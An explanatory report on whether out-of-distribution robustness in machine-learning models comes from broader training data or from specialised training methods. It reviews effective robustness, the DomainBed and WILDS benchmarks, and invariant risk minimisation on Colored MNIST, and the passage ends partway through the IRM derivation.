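# Does out-of-distribution robustness come mainly from broad training data or from specialised methods?

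## What is being compared, and how robustness is measured

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working on data that differ from its training data. Models often lack this ability. For example, a classifier that does well on test photographs from the same collection as its training data can do much worse on photographs from another country or camera. Researchers have debated whether the remedy is broader training data or a training method designed for robustness. They have mostly studied image classifiers, where they can compare thousands of models. The same question now arises for language models, where the concern is whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that the training did not contain.

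The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the common example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If the cows in the training photographs mostly stand on pasture and the camels mostly on desert sand, the model can classify nearly all of them correctly from the ground alone. It may then misclassify a camel in a green field as a cow.

The difference between the training photographs and the ones the model is later used on is a *distribution shift*. Data from the training distribution are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from any other distribution are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Both labels depend on the training set, so cows on sand are OOD for this model but would be ID for one trained on photographs of desert ranches.

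A *domain* is a source or style of data, such as photographs, pencil sketches or one hospital's scans. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) defines domain generalisation formally. The goal is to train a model $f$ on $M$ domains, each with its own distribution $P_j(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels, so that it minimises the expected error on a test domain $P_{te}$. The test domain differs from all the training domains, and none of its examples are used in training.

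Plain training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), makes no attempt to aim at the test domain. It pools all $n$ training examples and picks the model with the lowest average error:

$$f_{ERM} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction $f(x_i)$ is when the true label is $y_i$. Nothing in the formula depends on where an example came from, or on why a feature predicts the label. If attending to grass lowers the average error, ERM will favour a model that attends to grass.

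A *shortcut*, often called a "spurious correlation" in the literature, is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in general. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data. Medical shortcuts can harm patients. Stanford HAI describes a set of lung X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often already had a chest tube, the treatment for it. A model that looks for the tube will miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

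### What "more data" can mean

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can minimise the true average error on the training distribution, be nearly perfect there, and still fail on another distribution. Because the proof concerns the true average and not a finite sample, even unlimited data from the training distribution would not help.

People who say that more data would fix the problem may mean three different things: more examples of the kind already in the training set; more kinds of data, such as night shots, drawings or images from other continents (*data breadth*); or examples of the kind used in the test (*coverage*). A model that has trained on ten thousand sketches and then recognises sketches is useful, but it has not generalised to a new domain.

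Breadth and coverage are hard to tell apart in training sets gathered from the web. Small experiments have the same problem, because most start from a model pretrained on other data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that the formal definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which may already carry information about that domain.

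Breadth is also not a single quantity that one can increase. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained image models on six web sources separately and found that each source helped with different shifts. Models trained on stock photographs from Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on pictures from Reddit did best on objects in odd poses and settings. When they mixed two of the sources equally, the model's robustness fell between that of the models trained on each source alone.

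### Borderline cases between data and method

A *specialised method* changes the training objective, weights or procedure to try to improve OOD performance while keeping the data fixed. The clearest examples are the domain generalisation algorithms that *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares with ERM. They include invariant learning, which favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. Some other techniques are harder to classify.

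Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as cropped, blurred or recoloured versions. The designer picks alterations that should not change the correct answer. This enlarges the training set, but every new image comes from an existing one. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) class augmentation as a robustness intervention, which in this report's terms is a specialised method. This seems right for augmentation that only transforms existing images.

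Methods that use image generators are hard to classify as either broad data or specialised methods. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one program to find the object in each training image, another to cut it out, and a generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. The generator was trained on a separate, large image collection, so the new backgrounds add some of that collection's breadth to the training data. A gain from this mixture is therefore not clear evidence for either side.

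Reweighting gives rarer examples more weight, so that the few cows on sand together count as much in the average as the many on grass. It is a specialised method because it adds no images. It requires the training data to include some cows on sand already, and usually requires someone to have labelled the backgrounds.

*Targeted data* are examples that someone chose or wrote to teach a particular generalisation, such as photographs of cows deliberately taken on sand. Choosing these examples requires a theory of what the model will otherwise get wrong, much as designing a method does, so targeted data belong in a separate category between broad training data and specialised methods.

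### Effective robustness

If a new technique raises a model's accuracy on sketches by five points, it may have made the model more robust, or it may just have produced a better classifier whose accuracy rose everywhere. Taori and colleagues illustrate this problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops fourteen points under the shift, compared with five for the first.

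Their solution is *effective robustness*, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f) = acc_{OOD}(f) - \beta(acc_{ID}(f))$$

The function $\beta$ comes from baseline models, trained without any robustness technique. One plots their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy and fits a trend. The fit is a straight line on the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

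$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

As an example with invented numbers, let $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 3$, so that the shift divides every baseline model's odds by three. A baseline model with 90% ID accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which the shift reduces to 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. A baseline model with 75% ID accuracy falls to even odds, or 50%. Suppose model A scores 90% ID and 77% OOD, while model B scores 75% ID and 60% OOD. A is far more accurate on the OOD test, but B outperforms a baseline model of the same ID accuracy by a much wider margin, since $\rho(A) = 0.77 - 0.75 = 0.02$ and $\rho(B) = 0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$.

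B may still not be worth using. Suppose it was made by applying a robustness technique to a plain model that scored 90% and 75%. The technique then lowered OOD accuracy by fifteen points. Taori and colleagues call this change in OOD accuracy *relative robustness*, and they say a useful technique should score above zero on both measures.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, in 213 test conditions. Seventy-eight of the models were baselines, and 86 used some robustness intervention, such as special augmentation or adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the model). Another 30 had trained on much more data. The tests included synthetic shifts, which add noise, blur or fog to existing images, and natural shifts, which use unmodified images from elsewhere. The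 natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a careful re-creation of the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

The interventions helped against synthetic shifts, but little of this carried over to the re-collected test sets, where most of them left models near the baseline trend. The correlation between a model's effective robustness to image corruptions and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, and the corresponding correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05.

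Extra data did better, but only slightly and not reliably. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

Sheer quantity was not the cause. When Taori and colleagues thinned the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, or cut the number of classes, accuracy changed and effective robustness did not. (They note that thinning one dataset is an imperfect stand-in for adding new sources.)

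Some exceptions favoured specialised methods. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models gained 4.9 to 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but their relative robustness was negative. The evidence for methods was stronger on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. With extra data, effective robustness on the same test reached 29.1 points.

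The testbed also contained no domain generalisation algorithms, the methods aimed most specifically at the problem, so the study provides no direct evidence about them. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real data would probably need new algorithmic ideas.

### The line between ordinary and OOD accuracy

Effective robustness is measured relative to a trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how general this trend is across more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers. It plotted ID against OOD accuracy on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale.

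For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The share of variance the line explained ($R^2$) was 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.997 from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to a re-creation of its test set. Varying the share of CIFAR-10 used for training from 1% to 80% moved a model along the line.

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model that explains the line. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and tilts the axis between the clouds in a random direction $\Delta$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit transform undoes $\Phi$,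 leaving a quantity that the shift multiplies by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, which gives a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The tilt adds a term in $\theta\cdot\Delta$, but this term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.

The argument requires that $\theta$ be independent of $\Delta$. Pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$, in which case the pretrained model can be above the line, which supports the case for broad data. There is also some support for specialised methods: if the clouds are stretched instead of round, added noise breaks the line, and ridge regularisation (a penalty on large weights) does improve robustness.

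The pretraining experiments also gave mixed results. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further on the smaller task dataset) stayed on the earlier line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helped the models handle varied viewpoints, which would not help with satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead.

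Pretraining also makes it unclear which test set is the "ordinary" one. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned Flickr photographs. Each group looked more robust when the ordinary test came from the other group's training source, because its low score on that test lowered the predicted out-of-distribution accuracy it had to beat.

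Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both test sets at once. By this measure, the average effective robustness of CLIP-style models trained on LAION, a collection of web images and their captions, fell from 5.96 points to zero. The models' accuracy on sketches had not changed, but their OOD accuracy was about what one would expect from their accuracy on the two ordinary tests together. Shi and colleagues add that test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may be less OOD for web-trained models, which is the coverage problem again.

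### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides and the test slides come from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the toy model predicts.

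The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. Earlier studies could easily have missed this, because the downward slopes disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and pooled all ten networks in one plot. In such cases, anyone who picks a model by its ID accuracy will miss the most robust one.

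Wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant input features, can be enough to produce the same reversal, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where the accuracy trend is weak, the trend in how often pairs of models agree is also weak. A weak agreement trend is therefore a warning sign that can be checked without OOD labels.

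A linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy may mean that the benchmark doesn't test whether models rely on shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes this reliance, and show that the linear relationship then disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited show the relationship. On such a benchmark, a method that removes shortcuts has no advantage over ERM, so equal performance is weak evidence against the method.

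Averaging over a whole test set can also hide robustness failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which models with better ordinary accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. In a set of 71,433 chest X-ray images, the correlation between the two accuracies across models was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of those images it was −0.60. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the negative correlation also held for a group of models not used to select the subsets. However, an optimiser selected the images to produce this pattern, and the size of the subsets varied greatly. In PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest such subset had 250 of the 3,929 images.

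## DomainBed and WILDS: specialised methods tested against plain training

None of the 204 ImageNet models was trained with a domain generalisation algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested those algorithms in 2020, using a software testbed called DomainBed. Researchers were proposing new algorithms every year but evaluating them with different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so any of these differences could have produced a reported gain. DomainBed evaluates every algorithm with the same procedure and uses plain training (ERM) as the baseline.

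### How DomainBed works

Each of the seven datasets has the same classes in several domains. In Terra Incognita, the domains are four locations where automatic cameras photographed wildlife, and in Rotated MNIST, they are six angles of rotation for handwritten digits. The other datasets are PACS (described earlier), VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Colored MNIST. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one domain, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain.

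"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight algorithms. Four of these try to make the network's internal features similar across domains, so that the classifier cannot rely on anything specific to one domain. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features, and MMD uses a more general measure of the distance between feature distributions. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features while training the main network to produce features that prevent this, and C-DANN does the same within each class.

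Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with the labels blended to match. MLDG uses meta-learning. It treats some training domains as unseen and adjusts the model so that what it learns from the others also improves its performance on them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

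All these algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of these settings, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

### The results

The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains across the seven datasets, under three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The figures are from the first version of the study, before Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended it to fourteen algorithms.

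| Algorithm | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving one domain out | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

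No algorithm beats ERM by as much as one point under any of the rules for choosing hyperparameters. When hyperparameters are chosen on the training domains, CORAL scores 0.2 points higher than ERM, and Mixup scores 0.1 points higher than ERM.

These averages hide some differences. All nine algorithms in the first column score about 98% on Rotated MNIST and about 52% on Colored MNIST, so those two of the seven datasets barely distinguish them. On Office-Home, Mixup reached 69.0% against ERM's 67.5%, a gap much larger than the standard errors. The poor averages of IRM and group DRO come mostly from DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On the other six datasets, they were usually within about a point of ERM.

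ERM also beat the best results that earlier papers had published for specialised algorithms, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected this was because they used a larger network than most earlier work (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18), stronger data augmentation, more careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, all the available digits instead of a subset of 1,000. They added that the result did not refute the earlier papers, since some of the competing algorithms might also improve with the same techniques. They claimed only that large improvements over ERM on these datasets had proved hard to get, not that no algorithm could beat it.

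DomainBed is evidence that eight methods added little to ERM. It held the data fixed, so it gives no estimate of what more varied data would have added, although it is often taken as support for the "broader data" view. Its ERM baseline also had some help from pretraining data and from a specialised method, augmentation. Except on the two datasets of digits, every network began with pretrained weights, so the hidden domain may not have been truly unseen, a problem that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* raises. Training also included random cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features, which can improve OOD accuracy if the removed features are the shortcuts.

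### Choosing hyperparameters without the test domain

Researchers normally choose hyperparameters by measuring accuracy on a validation set that resembles the test data. Domain generalisation has no such set, because a domain is no longer unseen once someone has tuned a model on it. Some earlier researchers did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its designer specifies how to choose its hyperparameters, and that every way of choosing relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

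The simplest way to choose hyperparameters is to hold back a fifth of the images from each training domain and pick the values that give the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. It also puts any method that removes shortcuts at a disadvantage. A shortcut still predicts the label in the held-back images, so a model that ignores it will tend to score lower there, and choosing by that score will favour hyperparameters that weaken the method.

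Choosing hyperparameters by leaving out one training domain at a time is closer to the real task. Researchers train a model on the other training domains, measure its accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. They then retrain on all the training domains with the hyperparameters that had the highest average accuracy. This rule performed worse. ERM's average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%, mostly because its accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 52.0% to 34.2%.

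The third rule, an "oracle", picks the hyperparameters that do best on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but they use it to estimate how much better selection could help, and they allow only one test-domain evaluation per hyperparameter combination. The oracle raised accuracy by about two points on average. On Terra Incognita, choosing better hyperparameters for ERM helped more than switching to a specialised algorithm. The oracle raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, while the best specialised algorithm beat ERM by only 2.1 points under the first rule and 0.4 under the oracle.

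### WILDS: hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about their datasets. They asked why a network trained only on realistic photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, and noted that the easiest practical solution would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons, which would broaden the coverage of the training data. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. It is harder to collect labelled examples from a hospital that has not yet bought the software.

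*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets of this more realistic kind. One has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the task is to identify the animal in pictures from cameras not in the training set. Another is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset mentioned earlier, with tissue images from five hospitals. Others contain satellite images from different years and regions, molecules, product reviews and computer code. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose realistic splits between training and test data.

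On every WILDS dataset, plain training (ERM) performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution, and the gap remained when Koh and colleagues tried existing methods for distribution shift. Those methods could have narrowed the gap without closing it, but Salaudeen and colleagues cite WILDS and DomainBed as evidence that no domain generalisation method consistently outperforms ERM.

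Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance. They also list several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as new locations for a model that recognises objects for self-driving cars. WILDS can therefore be used to study what helps when a shift lowers performance, but not to estimate how often shifts do so.

Some of the datasets also test for poor performance on groups that are present in the training data. In the satellite dataset, where the task is to identify land use, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, although the training set contained images from both regions. Including a region in the training data was evidently not enough to make the model work well there.

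Gains in robustness also do not transfer reliably between datasets. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

A developer who can collect unlabelled images from the new setting can also use *self-learning*, in which a model keeps training on those images, using its own predictions as labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved results on the tumour images but not on satellite images or microscope images of cells. According to the paper, self-learning helps when the shift is systematic, as with a single new hospital, whereas the test sets for the other two datasets mix many domains. Because self-learning requires data from the test domain, it does not solve the problem that DomainBed poses, but it may be practical when a hospital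 can run the model on its own scans before relying on it.

### Could these benchmarks have shown a benefit?

As described earlier, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues object to benchmarks with accuracy on the line, and their objection applies directly to these results. According to Stanford HAI, their audit drew its datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. They call a benchmark *misspecified* when a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the OOD test. ERM may even do best on such a benchmark, because a method that discards some of those correlations loses useful information.

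The objection can explain DomainBed's results only if shortcuts do harm that the average scores don't show and specialised methods do better than ERM where that harm occurs.

There is good evidence for hidden harm. In their work on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD images each model classified correctly. To find the subsets described earlier, they picked $S$ of the $d$ images so as to minimise the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy:

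$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^d} \text{corr}(acc_{ID}, acc_{OOD}^{s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert s \rVert_1 = S$$

Here $s$ marks the images in the subset, and $acc_{OOD}^{s}$ lists the models' accuracies on it. There are too many subsets to check, so they let $s$ take values between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to find an approximate solution.

The largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower contained 25% of the test images in Terra Incognita, 30% in VLCS, and 25% or 40% in the tumour dataset, depending on the hospital. In a WILDS dataset of toxic online comments, it contained about half of the examples. The Terra Incognita subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, but left out photographs of bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, like those in the training data.

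The optimiser might simply have selected difficult or mislabelled images. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on the images that models most often got wrong, and found it was near zero instead of negative. They also selected chest X-rays with one family of architectures and tested the selection on another, and the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

Some descriptions of this result overstate it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.3 is weak and does not imply that the best model overall comes last on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of aggregation,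 but in the published abstract they say only that it "can be".

The evidence that specialised methods would do better on these images is much weaker. The models in the search differ in architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not compare training methods. They have released the selected subsets, so one could test the objection directly by training models with CORAL or IRM and comparing them with ERM on those subsets.

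DomainBed partly tests this objection, because it includes Colored MNIST, a dataset with a deliberate shortcut. When hyperparameters were chosen on the training domains, no algorithm beat ERM even on this dataset. IRM beat ERM, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when hyperparameters were chosen on the test domain. This partly supports the objection, since a benchmark with a harmful shortcut did reveal an advantage that the others did not. But the advantage depended on information that a developer facing an unseen domain does not have.

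One could reply to this objection that a correlation that holds across real hospitals or cameras is not spurious, and that a model is right to use it. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that this considers only the average, and that the same correlation can still harm some group of patients. For the chest X-rays, they found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs). The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as success. DomainBed and WILDS give a hospital that cares about overall accuracy little reason to prefer a shortcut-removing method, but their averages are not much help to a hospital concerned with its worst-served patients.

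Salaudeen and colleagues also tested broadly pretrained vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the datasets. For these models, the correlation between the two accuracies was positive even on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour images. They warn against reading this as robustness. Both sets of images may have been equally unlike the models' training data, or both may have been included in it, since many of the datasets are public.

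### A benchmark of newer methods in 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM with eight methods more recent than those in DomainBed. They are for models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound, and many are designed to stop the model from relying too heavily on one input.

The benchmark has six datasets covering three kinds of task. In the first, models recognise actions such as cutting and pouring in a kitchen that was not in the training data, or actions such as eating and swimming performed by cartoon characters instead of humans and animals. In the second, they diagnose faults in an electric motor from its vibration and sound at a new rotation speed. In the third, they judge whether a speaker in a video is expressing a positive or negative opinion, including when they are trained on English and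 tested on Chinese. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks and chose all hyperparameters using the training domains.

They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. That fits the opinion task, where the best method led by 1.0 point. It arguably also fits the dataset of humans, animals and cartoons, where the best method led by 2.0 points and results varied by a similar amount between random seeds. It does not fit the kitchens, where the best method led by 5.1 points using video and audio, or the motors, where the best method led by 8.3 points.

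The winners differed, however. A method called MBCD came first on the kitchens but last on the motors, where it fell slightly below ERM. Picking the winner after seeing the test results makes specialised methods look better than they would to someone who had to choose in advance. *OOD-Chameleon* tries to help with that choice by training a classifier on a collection of datasets with different shifts to predict which algorithms will suit a new dataset.

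Still, Dong and colleagues' tables are more favourable to the methods than their summary suggests. Three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ERM in all four of these comparisons, and MOOSA's lead averaged 3.8 points. The main reason to doubt the gains is that they depended on the network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers on the two action datasets, MOOSA fell below ERM on both, and the best method's lead shrank to 0.7 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on the other. All five methods they retested, including ERM, did worse on the kitchen dataset with transformers than with the original networks, so the lead there did not shrink because ERM improved.

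Dong and colleagues also compared changing the method with changing the data, which DomainBed did not do. They trained ERM on one source domain at a time and then on all the available sources together. They concluded that adding a diverse source domain helps more than any specialised method they tested.

| Accuracy on the hidden domain (%) | Kitchens | Humans, animals, cartoons | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
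| ERM, one source, average over sources | 51.3 | 61.5 | 42.6 |
| ERM, best single source for each target | 52.7 | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| ERM, all sources | 59.8 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| Best specialised method, all sources | 64.9 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

The first, third and fourth rows are the ones that Dong and colleagues compare. On the motors, going from one source to all of them raised ERM's accuracy by 27.3 points, more than three times the gain from the best method. (They describe this as the effect of one additional domain, but the motor dataset has four domains, so training went from one speed to three.)

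The result for the motors is different in the second row, which one can work out from the detailed results and which uses the most useful single source for each target. ERM's accuracy is already 65.7% with that source, and adding the other speeds gains only 4.2 points, about half the gain from the best specialised method. For two of the four speeds, ERM did better when trained on the best single speed than on all three. Most of the 27-point gain seems to have come from including a speed similar to the one in the test, which is closer to coverage than to breadth. The conclusion still holds on the other two datasets, where the extra sources gain 7.0 and 6.1 points over the best single source, compared with 5.1 and 2.0 for the best method.

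Even those gains may not be due to variety alone. Dong and colleagues did not hold the number of videos constant, so a model trained on two kitchens was also trained on more videos than a model trained on one.

They also tested models with far broader pretraining, again without training on the source domains. On humans, animals and cartoons, the largest version of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned web images, reached 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method and 92.8% for a model trained directly on the target domain. On the kitchens, the same CLIP model reached only 33.0%, and the best of the broadly pretrained models, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached 39.7%, far below ERM's 59.8%. Web images probably include many cartoons of characters eating and running, but fewer first-person views of hands closing a drawer. These models also could not process the motors' vibration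 signals, so a developer would still have to collect data and train a model for that task.

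## Colored MNIST and Waterbirds: when the training data contains a known shortcut

On most datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, nobody knows how much the models rely on shortcuts, so a tie between plain training (ERM) and a specialised method is hard to interpret. Colored MNIST and Waterbirds avoid this problem because researchers put the shortcut into the training data and know how often it holds. Specialised methods have made much larger gains over ERM on these two datasets than in DomainBed's averages.

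### How plain training fails on Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, using its final label to choose the colour. The colour agrees with that label 90% of the time in one training environment (their term for a domain) and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

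ERM pools the two training environments. On the pooled data, a model that goes by colour is right 85% of the time, and a model that goes by shape is right 75% of the time. The most accurate rule is to follow colour every time, because colour is more often right when the two disagree. Colour is right and shape wrong for 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of the digits, while shape is right and colour wrong for 0.75 × 0.15 = 11%. In the test environment, following colour gives the right answer 10% of the time.

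The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM came close to this, scoring 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained by ERM on greyscale copies scored 73.0% there, so the digits themselves were not the problem. More digits from the same two training environments would not have helped.

### Invariant risk minimisation, step by step

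Pooling the data discards the record of which environment each digit came from. That record is enough to distinguish colour from shape, because colour predicts the label better in one environment than in the other, while shape predicts it equally well in both. IRM is designed to find features, such as shape, whose link to the label is the same in every environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, IRM is the problem

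$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

ERM minimises the same sum. The constraint requires $w$ to also be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. For the usual loss functions, the best classifier outputs the average label given the features, so that average must be the same in every environment.

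If the two labels, the two colours and the two kinds of shape are coded as +1 and −1, the average label among digits with colour +1 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in one training environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the other. No single classifier based on colour is therefore best in both. Among digits with shape +1, the average label is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, so the same classifier based on shape is best in both. This is not true of a classifier that uses both features, because the average label for a digit with shape +1 and colour −1 is −0.5 in one environment and about −0.14 in the other.

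Checking the constraint means solving a separate minimisation for each environment every time $\Phi$ changes. This is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty for breaking it. The penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is the best classifier for an environment and changes smoothly. A more obvious penalty was the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. In a small worked example, this distance jumped at exactly the point where the model ignores the shortcut, because the best classifier gives an enormous weight to a feature that $\Phi$ has almost removed.

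One loophole remained. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing $w$ at the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The practical version, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \Big]$$

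The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if one scaled all the model's outputs slightly up or down. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy.

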